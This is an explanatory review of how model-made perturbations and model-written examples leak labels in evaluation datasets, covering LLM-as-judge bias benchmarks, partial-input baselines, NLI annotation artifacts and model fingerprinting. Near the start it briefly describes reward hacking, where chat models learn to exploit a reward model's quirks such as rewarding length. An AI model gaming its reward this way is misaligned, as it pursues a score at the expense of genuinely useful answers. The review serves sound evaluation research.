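# Artifacts in adversarial datasets built by having language models perturb examples

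## Benchmarks built from model-made edits, and how they can give away the answer

Researchers and companies use language models, called judges, to grade the answers of other language models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. It described three versions: the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, scores a single answer, or grades an answer with a reference solution available. Judges are attractive because human raters are slow and expensive, and GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

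A reward model does a similar job, but it returns only a numerical score for an answer to a question. It learns to do this from ranked pairs of answers. Developers then train chat models to produce high-scoring answers, so the chat models learn to exploit the reward model's quirks. If longer answers get extra points, for example, the chat model learns to pad. This is called reward hacking, and *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the benchmark JudgeBiasBench, gives it as one reason to measure judges' biases.

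Ordinary data is poorly suited to measuring whether a judge is biased towards a property such as length, because longer answers are often better too, and a judge that favours them may be judging correctly. Researchers therefore take an existing answer, deliberately change one property, and check whether the verdict changes. The change is called a perturbation, and the property, such as length or tone, is the target feature. Zheng and colleagues ran an early test on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%, or two of the 23. All three judges had correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical.

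GPT-4 was both the rewriter (the model that makes the perturbation) and one of the judges there. The padded answers were longer than the originals and also opened with a passage in GPT-4's own phrasing, so the failure rates don't show whether the judges reacted to the length or to the phrasing. This hardly matters with 23 answers, but later benchmarks apply the same method to hundreds of answers per bias, and the rewriter may make the same unintended changes in hundreds of them.

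### How one item comes about

Take an invented example. The question is how many legs a lobster has, and the builder of the benchmark starts with two short answers, typed carelessly:

- Better answer: "Ten, its a decapod."
- Worse answer: "Eight, its like a spider."

The builder sends the worse answer to a rewriter with an instruction such as "make this longer without adding information". In CALM, their framework from *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask for additions that are on topic "but semantically redundant". The rewriter might return, "A lobster has eight legs. It is like a spider in this respect, which means that the number of legs on a lobster comes to eight."

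A second model or a person then checks the new pair and discards it if the worse answer has become the better one. The builder shuffles the two answers so that their position doesn't reveal which is better, and stores a label identifying the better one. A judge then receives the question with both answers. If it chose "ten" before the edit and chooses "eight" afterwards, the builder counts a case of length bias. Some benchmarks count these flips, while others report accuracy on the edited pairs.

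### Rules, edits and texts written to order

Some benchmarks alter text with fixed rules instead of a language model. *BabelJudge* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses rules that cut the last sentences, shuffle sentences, change numbers, remove names or, to probe for length bias, append repeated sentences. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) describes rules that disturb only spelling and punctuation, so no content word changes or moves. They run on standard Python code with a fixed random seed, so anyone can reproduce them. Because the builder knows exactly what a rule did to the text, the artifacts can be described precisely, though they may still be easy to spot, as when an answer contains the same sentence twice. The altered text is also less realistic, since few real answers look like that.

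When a language model edits a text, the result reads naturally, but the benchmark's builder controls only the instructions, not the exact edits. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) introduces four of its seven biases with fixed templates, which leave the body of the answer unchanged. It introduces the other three (length, emotional tone and cited authority) with model rewrites, which also bring in surface edits. Human raters found no measurable change in quality, and the paper uses this as part of its evidence that any shift in a judge's score is bias. The ratings are reasonable evidence that quality didn't cause the shift, but weaker evidence that length or tone did, because two equally good texts can still differ in many small ways that affect the score.

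The remaining option is to have a model write a new text. For part of their data, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write both the better and the worse answer from an official solution, before any lengthening. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write new wrong answers for training. A new text has no original to compare it with, so nobody can list what else changed. And if a model writes the wrong answers while the right ones come from somewhere else, authorship alone may be enough to tell them apart.

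### Three faults

The lobster pair shows the problem with a one-sided feature. If the builder always lengthens the worse answer, the rule "pick the shorter one" gets every item right without any knowledge of lobsters. Builders usually choose this design on purpose, to test whether length can pull a judge towards a wrong answer. But a judge biased towards shorter answers will look robust whether or not it has checked any facts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a bias of this kind in Claude, which scored −0.12 on a scale where zero is neutral and positive scores favour answers with added filler. GPT-4o was close to zero, and three other judges scored between 0.24 and 0.44.

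The data in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the same layout. Llama-3.3-70B was used to build three sets of 500 pairs. It added invented citations, confident phrasing or textbook formatting to the wrong answers and made the right answers plain or hesitant. With a standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer in 78.8% of the citation pairs and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%. A prompt that warned the judge to ignore citations raised these figures to 90.6% and 74.8%. The advice is sound, but a judge that always picked the answer without citations would do at least as well on this data, so accuracy cannot show whether a judge ignored the citations or voted against them.

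The rewriter's other habits can also give away the answer. Suppose the builder notices the length problem and has the rewriter trim its answer to "A lobster has eight legs, like a spider." Length now does little to distinguish the two answers, but punctuation still does. The better answer, which nobody edited, still has "its" with the apostrophe missing, while the worse one no longer has that error. Nobody asked for that correction, so it is an off-target change. Other off-target changes are harder to see, such as a preference for certain words or an even sentence rhythm. Together they can form a generation signature, which is a set of statistical traces showing that a model wrote or edited the text.

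Finally, the rewrite can break an item by making the wrong answer correct. For example, the rewriter could have returned "A lobster has eight walking legs, along with the two large claws at the front." This is correct, since the claws are the remaining two of the ten limbs. If the filter misses it, the label still marks the answer as worse, and a judge that accepts it is counted as biased towards length.

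Published samples contain items of this sort. One question from Yin and colleagues asks what link Wakefield's paper on autism in the *Lancet* confirmed. The answer labeled wrong states that Wakefield documented a link between vaccination and autism, which is roughly what the paper (later retracted as fraudulent) claimed. The answer labeled right denies any link but adds "not totally sure though". A judge could reasonably choose either. In another sample, the answer meant to be hesitant states flatly that nothing in particular happens to your hair and fingernails after you die. Yin and colleagues report that a manual check of 50 examples for each bias found that the edits read naturally and kept the factual content.

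A one-sided feature or a rewriter's signature can raise scores by letting a system reach the right label for the wrong reason, while a broken item lowers them by counting a correct answer as an error.

### Measuring how much the label leaks

Reading the items will catch some of the broken ones, but it will not catch a signature. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that people reason about examples one at a time, while a trained model picks up whatever recurs across the whole set. One missing apostrophe is uninformative, but if it turns up on the better answer in 400 of 500 items, a model can pass the test by picking the answer with the missing apostrophe. An artifact is a regularity of this kind, which comes from the way someone made the dataset and predicts the label without the intended reasoning.

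The standard check is the partial-input baseline, a system that receives only part of each item, too little to do the task. Feng and colleagues describe the procedure as choosing which part of the input to keep, cutting every training and test example down to that part, then training a new model from scratch on the reduced examples and testing it. The original version comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and two other groups found that a classifier could often do well without the first sentence.

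For a benchmark of judges, write each item as a question x, two answers a and b, and a label y that names the better answer. The full system computes f(x, a, b). Several cheaper systems can stand beside it:

- g(a, b) receives both answers and no question.
- g(a) receives one answer on its own and guesses whether it is the better or the worse member of its pair.
- A length rule receives two word counts and always picks the shorter answer (or always the longer).

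The leak is measured as the accuracy of g minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which is about 50% when the answers are shuffled. If g is a rule that uses only length and it reaches 80%, then length alone leaks the label by 30 points. If a judge scores 82% on the same items, we can't tell from that score whether it checked every fact or none.

The choice of g needs care because answers can often be judged without the question. "A lobster has eight legs" is false whatever the question, and a strong language model used as g would recognize that, so it would score well even on a clean dataset. For natural language inference, Poliak and colleagues distinguished background knowledge about the world, which may be fair to use, from statistical irregularities in the data, which are not. Crude systems are more informative here because they rely less on background knowledge.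 A length rule uses none, and a classifier that counts words uses very little, provided that its training and test questions do not overlap.

It also helps to run more than one baseline, because a low score from one rules out only one kind of leak. Suppose the worse answer is always 50% longer than the better one, but answers range from ten words to a thousand depending on the question. The length of a single answer then reveals almost nothing, so a g(a) based on length stays near chance, while the length rule, which compares the two answers, is always right. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case for inference. They put one code word in each sentence and chose the words so that only the two together revealed the label. No system limited to one sentence could beat chance, but a system that saw both could score 100% without doing any inference.

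### A leak is not yet a finding about the judge

A high score from g shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a given judge uses it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) draws the same distinction for inference models. Off-the-shelf judges have never trained on the benchmark's labels, so they can benefit from an artifact only if a preference they already have happens to favor the correct answer.

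*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) clearly demonstrates how model-made edits can give away the answer, though on a slightly different task. Judges read the log of an AI agent's run and name the step where it went wrong. The benchmark Who&When Pro creates these errors by adding an instruction that causes the agent's own language model to make a mistake at one chosen step, after which the run resumes. In 311 logs from a text-game agent, the resumed steps happened to contain no written reasoning, so picking the last step with reasoning finds the error in 310 of them. A simple word-based classifier that looks at each step in isolation finds all 311.

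GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59% on the same logs. If they had used the shortcut, they would have scored close to 100%. Xu and Gao then moved the cue to the final step of the run by filling the empty reasoning fields after the error with a bland sentence. Of the three judges' 536 correct answers, one changed to the final step.

The result reversed for two small open models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels. These judges scored 99.7% or higher on the original logs, but lost between 31 and 99 points when a model wrote plausible, task-related reasoning into the steps after the error. The two off-the-shelf judges in that test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, lost 4 and 9 points. The leak had done little for judges that never saw the labels, but it was most of what the fine-tuned judges had learned. Reward models therefore need particular care, since they are trained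 on labelled pairs.

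## Inference datasets written by crowd workers, then by language models

Researchers first measured leaks like these in data that people had written. The task was natural language inference, which pairs a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", with a hypothesis. Each hypothesis gets one of three labels. "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because it must be true if the premise is. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise doesn't settle whether it's true.

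These examples come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a 2015 set of about 570,000 pairs. Its builders used captions of Flickr photos as premises. They showed each caption, without the photo, to a crowd worker, who wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. MultiNLI, which followed with over 400,000 pairs, used the same procedure on a wider range of texts, including fiction, letters and telephone calls. In both datasets, workers wrote each sentence to fit a label chosen beforehand. The builder of a judge benchmark also sets the label first when asking a rewriter to lengthen the worse answer.

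### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, a simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in a text, using only the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the kinds of text it had trained on and 52.3% on other kinds, compared with about 35% for guessing. The hypotheses alone therefore reveal enough about the labels to raise accuracy by about 33 points on SNLI and 17 to 19 on MultiNLI.

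To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word w and label l:

log [ p(w, l) / ( p(w) p(l) ) ]

This is zero if the word is no more common under that label than elsewhere, and it rises as more of the word's uses fall under that label. They added 100 to every count to keep rare words from topping the lists.

The lists show how workers wrote each kind of sentence. For an entailment, they made the caption vaguer: a dog became an "animal", a guitar an "instrument", a beach "outdoors", and an exact number was replaced with "at least" a smaller one. For a neutral sentence, they added a plausible detail ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or a purpose, as in "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the person was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity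 a photo might show. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos were of dogs. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose examples include "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose "to catch a stick".

The length of a hypothesis also helped predict its label. Neutral hypotheses had a median of 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailments had 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis-only classifier can't exploit this overlap because it doesn't see the premise.

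None of the telltale words was very frequent, which Gururangan and colleagues took to mean that workers had many different tricks. Phrases give further clues to the label. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, and found that 85.2% of SNLI hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. A classifier that used only such patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one that used only single words.

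Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into an easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. They retested three strong inference systems of the time, which read both sentences. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap was wider on MultiNLI, where DIIN scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part for the kinds of text seen in training. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such systems rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress.

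The gap is suggestive, but it doesn't show how DIIN reached its answers. The hard part contains only pairs that fastText got wrong, so a system that had learned only what fastText learned would score zero on it. DIIN got almost three-quarters of those pairs right, so it must have used the premise or patterns in the hypothesis that fastText missed. The hard part may also contain a higher proportion of ambiguous pairs than the rest of the test set, which would lower the score of even a system that reasoned well.

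### Ten datasets, and where their leaks came from

In the same year, Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only classifier on ten inference datasets. People had written the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI. For five others, people had only judged pairs that a program or an existing source supplied. The remaining three were "recast", meaning a program had converted data from another task into sentence pairs.

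The classifier beat the most-common-label guess on six of the ten datasets. The largest gap was on SNLI, where it scored 69.0% against 34.3% for the guess, and on MultiNLI it scored about 20 points above the guess. On four datasets whose sentences were not written on request, it gave every item the most common label. This seems to argue against asking people to write sentences for a given label, but Poliak and colleagues were reluctant to draw a general rule, and one of the recast datasets leaked label information as badly as MultiNLI.

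They also introduced a simple measure of how much a single word gives away:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

Poliak and colleagues measured p(l | w), the share of hypotheses containing the word w that have the label l. In the SNLI data they examined, "sleeping" appeared 108 times, with a p(contradiction | sleeping) of 0.88. "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in hypotheses labeled contradiction. In a dataset with three equally common labels, an uninformative word would have a value near 0.33 for each label. A high value matters only if the word is also common, so they ranked their giveaway words by frequency. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applies the same measure to word pairs in SNLI and finds that hypotheses containing "nobody is" are always labeled contradiction.

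In FN+, one of the recast datasets, a hypothesis's grammar often gave away its label. A program had made each hypothesis by replacing one word of a sentence with a supposed paraphrase. Good replacements produced entailments, while bad ones did not and often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked by hand 50 hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 it had correctly labelled as not entailed, and found that 88% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 20% of the second. Few individual words gave away the label, so a search for such words would have missed most of this leak. FN+ is the closest of the ten datasets to a modern perturbation benchmark, since its artifact came from an automatic edit.

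The other was SPR, where the classifier scored 86.6% without the premise, above the best published result for systems that used it. Its hypotheses state properties of the people and things in a sentence, for instance that some experts "were sentient" or that a campaign was sentient. Anyone can judge these without the premise, so the result reflects knowledge about the world at least as much as any quirk of the dataset, and cleaning up the wording wouldn't get rid of the high score.

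### Whether inference models use the leak

Many researchers took the 2018 results to mean that models trained on SNLI hadn't learned to reason from a premise at all. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) objected with a thought experiment in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. A person given examples without the premises has to work from whatever clues remain, but the same person may still learn to do the task properly when given complete examples. Likewise, a model trained on complete pairs may learn to use the premise, even though a hypothesis-only classifier has to rely on the remaining clues.

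To test such a model, the researchers took SNLI test pairs that were likely to contain artifacts because a crude classifier had labelled them correctly. They rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. For example, one hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, she was walking the ox through a green field, which made the pair a contradiction. In the new premise, she was riding it in the middle of the Sahara, which made the pair an entailment. The researchers made 300 such pairs, 50 for each possible change of label, and another 300 for a related task. One author edited the pairs and the other labelled them without seeing the intended labels, with substantial agreement.

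A hypothesis-only classifier gives the same answer before and after the edit, so it fails on every pair it had originally labelled correctly. RoBERTa, a language model that Srikanth and Rudinger had trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, did much better:

| Change of label | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|
| Contradiction to entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction to neutral | 78% |
| Neutral to contradiction | 78% |
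| Entailment to neutral | 76% |
| Entailment to contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral to entailment | 42% |

The average is 73%, well above chance but well below the 91% the same model scored on the normal test set. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, which is true of five rows, but in the last row it was below 50%. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to contain an added detail or purpose, and perhaps the model had learned to label such additions neutral even when the premise confirmed them. That would be an artifact overriding the evidence, though 50 examples is a small sample.

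"Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't" concludes that such baselines are only "agnostic warning signs". This seems right, but the title's "They Don't" is too strong for results from one model on two related datasets.

Others have found models that do ignore the premise fairly often. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* describes a test that needs no hand editing. It takes pairs that a model has labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaces each premise with one from another pair. The two sentences are then almost certainly unrelated, so the label should change to neutral. Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Models trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset with a weaker leak, did so in at least 97% of cases.

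A strong leak didn't always have this effect. In three reading-comprehension datasets, classifiers given only part of the input beat always guessing the most common label by 32 to 71 points, yet models trained on the full input still detected a swap more than 95% of the time. The test couldn't be run fairly on SNLI because its captions are so alike that a random premise was often relevant to the hypothesis. These results therefore don't directly contradict Srikanth and Rudinger's.

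GPT-3, which had not been fine-tuned on MultiNLI, changed its answer for 92.9% of the swapped MultiNLI pairs when its prompt contained no examples. With nine labelled examples in the prompt, three of each kind, it changed its answer for 62.0%, and its accuracy on the ordinary test rose. GPT-3 may have picked up cues from those examples, or it may have memorized parts of MultiNLI. If it did pick up cues from the examples, a judge whose prompt contains examples from a benchmark could do the same, and calling that judge "off the shelf" would be a little misleading.

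The hard set in *HypoNLI* gives an idea of how much misleading patterns can lower a model's accuracy. It contains only pairs in which every known giveaway pattern points to a wrong label. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on the hard pairs from SNLI and 98.9% on pairs where the patterns pointed to the right label. A model that relied entirely on the patterns would have scored close to zero on the hard pairs, while one that ignored them should have scored about the same on both groups, if the pairs were otherwise equally difficult. RoBERTa seems to have used both the premise and the patterns.

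### What a low baseline leaves open

Dataset builders also use these baselines to certify that their data is clean. After building their code-word example, Feng and colleagues looked for a similarly hidden cue in SNLI itself. They trained the language model BERT on hypotheses alone, and it scored 70.1%. When they added one word, the last noun of the premise, the score rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong.

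One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." With the extra word "camera", BERT correctly switched to contradiction. The nearest training examples described children smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues consider the extra word useless to a human reader, which is debatable here, since people generally smile for photos. Still, a model can guess correctly from "camera" and "crying" without using the premise's description of the boy, and no hypothesis-only test would detect this shortcut.

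*SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, reports a hypothesis-only check on two language models with 27 billion parameters each. Their F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 77% to 88% with the premise and 21% to 29% without it, below the 33.3% that random guessing would give. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

But the check appears to have used prompted models that never trained on SEA-NLI's labels, so they could not have learned that a certain phrase marks a contradiction in this dataset. Without a premise, a sensible model would answer "neutral" nearly every time. With three equally common labels and an F1 averaged over them, always answering "neutral" scores about 17%, so a sensible model should be expected to score roughly that low, below random guessing. A classifier trained on the labels would be a much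 more demanding test. Even that would detect only cues in the hypothesis, and the same limit applies to datasets whose builders use a baseline to discard easy items during collection.

### Giving the workers' instructions to language models

By 2023, language models could do the SNLI workers' job at a fraction of the price. Adam Poliak, who had led the ten-dataset study, and Grace Proebsting tested whether the models would produce the same artifacts. They reported the experiment in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) and in a longer version, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), which also reports gender stereotypes in the generated sentences.

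GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b received the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers, with only a request for a fixed output format added. Each model wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis per caption, for a third of SNLI's training captions and all the captions in its evaluation set. This produced 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model, with a matching selection from SNLI for comparison. For the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the contradiction in SNLI is "There are two women in the living room", and GPT-4's is "Two women are swimming in a pool."

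Before looking for leaks, they checked the labels by hand on 300 pairs from each dataset. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. They agreed with only 77.0% of the labels from a fourth model, PaLM 2, and dropped it. Most of the labels they disputed were entailments, where they accepted 70% of Mistral's and 84% of GPT-4's. Contradictions were much easier, and they accepted all 100 of GPT-4's.

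They then trained BERT on the hypotheses of each dataset and tested each resulting model on all four datasets. The table gives the accuracies; guessing would score about 33%.

| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
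| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

When trained and tested on hypotheses from the same source, BERT scored 86% to 96% on those written by language models and 72% on those written by crowd workers. Naive Bayes, a far simpler classifier that only counts single words, scored 80% to 92% on the models' hypotheses and 64% on SNLI. GPT-4's dataset leaked the most information about its labels of the four datasets, but its labels were also the most accurate, so a reader checking it pair by pair would have found very little wrong.

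The 88% in the top row is perhaps the strangest number, because a classifier trained only on sentences by human workers did better on GPT-4's sentences than on new sentences by those same workers. GPT-4 more likely used the same tricks as the workers, but more consistently, than reproduced SNLI from its training data. Proebsting and Poliak found little overlap in wording between the generated hypotheses and the originals, and a manual review of thousands of examples found different content rather than paraphrases. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. A classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored 65% on SNLI, presumably because the workers had many tricks that GPT-4 hardly used.

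Such artifacts were already known to carry over between some datasets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, found that what a hypothesis-only model learns from SNLI helps on MultiNLI, whose workers had similar instructions. It did not help on JOCI, where a program generated the hypotheses and people then judged them. Cues learned from MultiNLI slightly hurt performance on JOCI. This suggests that part of the pattern comes from the writing task, whoever does it. For example, anyone asked for a sentence that is definitely false of a photo will look for an activity incompatible with the one shown.

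### Why one model leaks more than thousands of workers

In SNLI's third of the training data, the most frequent giveaway word for contradiction was "sleeping", which appeared 1,747 times. In GPT-4's dataset it was "swimming", which appeared 16,281 times, and 92% of the hypotheses containing it were contradictions. GPT-4 used the exact phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of the contradictions it wrote. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often.

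Each generated dataset had 44,543 hypotheses per label. A rule that answers "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains *swimming* and "entailment" otherwise is right about 44% of the time on GPT-4's data, because it correctly labels about 15,000 contradictions and nearly all the entailments. The same rule with *sleeping* is right about 34% of the time on the SNLI data, barely better than guessing. Both words have a high p(contradiction | w), 0.92 for *swimming* and 0.84 for *sleeping*, but *swimming* appears in a third of the contradictions and *sleeping* in only about 3%.

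Proebsting and Poliak ran a fuller version of this comparison, giving a Naive Bayes classifier only the most informative words. With ten words, its accuracy was above 60% on each of the three generated datasets, but on SNLI it was only slightly above that of guessing the most common label.

Each crowd worker's habits mark only a small part of a dataset. If one worker always writes that people are sleeping and another always moves them to a living room, a classifier has to learn hundreds of such tricks. When one language model writes every example, its habits mark the whole dataset. Proebsting and Poliak prompted the model separately for each caption, so it had no record of what it had already written and was as likely to write "swimming in a pool" for the ten-thousandth caption as for the first. SNLI's workers were advised not to reuse the same sentence, and boredom would presumably also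 have led them to vary what they wrote.

The prompt adds to the problem because it is identical every time, and all three models picked up words from its examples. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and Mistral used "There" in 16,707 hypotheses, 99% of them entailments. "Sitting", from the example about pets on a couch, became one of the main signs that a Mistral hypothesis was a contradiction. The crowd workers had seen the same examples and also borrowed from them, but apparently not on this scale.

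A typical perturbation benchmark uses a single model to rewrite examples, with a fixed instruction for each bias. Editing a sentence leaves less room for the model's habits than writing one from scratch, so the traces may be fainter. They may also be harder to identify than a single telltale word such as "swimming". Researchers have trained classifiers to identify which model wrote a text when no single word is enough to do so.

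The experiment compares only three models with a large pool of people, uses one prompt, and doesn't test whether models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis would use the cues. Its main limitation is that Proebsting and Poliak deliberately studied unfiltered output, whereas most serious datasets go through some quality control.

### What filtering and newer instructions change

Deleting examples whose wording gives away the label can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if you remove every contradiction containing "no", the word appears only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. They thought it better to balance such words across the labels. Deletion also shrinks the dataset. In *HypoNLI*, removing the training pairs with the strongest giveaway patterns left 44% of SNLI. An inference system called ESIM scored 68.8% on the hard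 set when retrained on the remaining pairs, against 64.2% when trained on a random subset of the same size. On the full test set, it scored about two points lower with the filtered pairs than with the random subset.

A model can also write the text and people can label it afterwards. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) built *WANLI*, a dataset of 107,885 pairs, this way. They picked MultiNLI examples on which a trained model's predictions had been unstable, showed GPT-3 a few similar ones at a time and prompted it to write more of the same kind. An automatic filter kept the half of the output on which the trained model's predictions were least stable. Two crowd workers then labelled each pair. They could choose a different label from the one intended in GPT-3's prompt and could revise the wording.

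A hypothesis-only fastText classifier scored 41.6% on a version of WANLI with equal numbers of each label and 49.6% on the same amount of MultiNLI. So text written by a language model does not necessarily reveal the label more than text written by people. It is hard to say which step in building WANLI lowered the score, since testing each one separately would have meant paying for several more datasets. Having workers label the examples afresh probably helped. When GPT-3 was prompted for a contradiction and produced something neutral, a worker could label it neutral, which weakens the link between the patterns in GPT-3's attempted contradictions and the final label. Human rewriting does not explain the lower score, because workers revised only 3.5% of the examples, and in pilots, workers with more freedom to revise had reintroduced the familiar artifacts.

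In WANLI, unlike MultiNLI, the premise alone can help predict the label. A classifier given only the premises scored 42.9%, slightly more than the one given only the hypotheses. This can't happen in MultiNLI because every premise appears with all three labels, whereas GPT-3 wrote each WANLI premise, as well as its hypothesis, for one intended label. Apart from "not" and "no", the words that predicted WANLI's labels were mostly different from MultiNLI's and harder to explain. They included "second" and "was", which an auditor working from a list of known artifacts would have missed.

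*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) used two generators to write new hypotheses for sentences from Wikipedia, some in the style of MultiNLI and others in a style meant to avoid its cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 54.3% on MultiNLI's own test data, 65.5% on the hypotheses in its style and 41.9% on those meant to avoid its cues. Negation words appeared in 39% of the contradictions in the MultiNLI style and in none of those in the other style.

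The first two figures match Proebsting and Poliak's finding with GPT-4 that cues learned from human workers fit the generated version better than the original. The third shows that a style instruction can suppress known cues. It is weaker evidence about new cues, because the classifier had learned only those in MultiNLI. Finding out whether the cue-free items have artifacts of their own would require training a classifier on some of them and testing it on the rest.

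Relabelling examples with a model introduces new errors. For *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), GPT-4 wrote 1,157 hypotheses for mathematical sentences. When it later labelled the pairs, it marked 41.4% of those it had written to be neutral as entailment. Proebsting and Poliak had accepted 99% of GPT-4's neutral labels for photo captions. Keeping only the pairs where GPT-4's later label matches the intended one would discard a large part of the neutral class, and the remaining neutral pairs might well be the most stereotyped.

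## Whether a model's rewriting can be recognised

A generation signature can be much harder to notice than GPT-4's frequent use of "swimming". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, uses "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than other chat models of its time.

### Telling models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how distinctive models' answers are. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They fine-tuned an embedding model (a network that turns text into a list of numbers) on 10,000 answers per model to identify which model wrote each answer, then tested it on the other 1,000 per model. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

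Simpler methods had already worked on a smaller scale. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) counted short sequences of words, letters and parts of speech, and could usually tell from the counts whether a person, ChatGPT or Flan T5 had written a text.

Sun and colleagues then changed the texts to find out which features carried the signature. They ran most of these tests on both the five chat models and four smaller open models. Guessing among those four would be right 25% of the time.

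| Version of the answers | Five chat models | Four open models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Prompt asks for one paragraph of at most 100 words | not tested | 93.0% |
| Prompt asks for plain text without formatting | not tested | 91.4% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting kept | 73.1% | 77.7% |
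| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% |

A careful benchmark builder might add similar length and plain-text instructions after noticing that edited answers are too long or have too many bullet points. These instructions lowered accuracy by only three to five points. Shuffling the words lowered it a little more, which means much of a model's signature is in which words it uses rather than their order.

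But word choice can't be the whole explanation, because a Chinese translation contains none of the original English words. Models must also differ in what they mention and in how much detail. If a benchmark takes its better and worse answers from different models, passing both through the same rewriter would make them look more alike, but a classifier could probably still tell them apart.

These classifiers had far more training data than most judge benchmarks could supply. With only 10 training examples, accuracy on the four open models was 40.3%. Closely related models were also harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier identified the right one 59.8% of the time.

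### Edits to someone else's text

All these tests identify the author of a whole text, but a benchmark builder needs to know whether a rewriter's edits to someone else's answer can be recognised.

The closest evidence comes from research on human writing that a model has polished. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five models polish 300 human-written texts to varying degrees. In one diary entry, GPT-4o capitalised "wednesday", changed "3:00am" to "3:00 AM" and put film titles between asterisks. These are off-target changes, like the corrected apostrophe in the lobster example.

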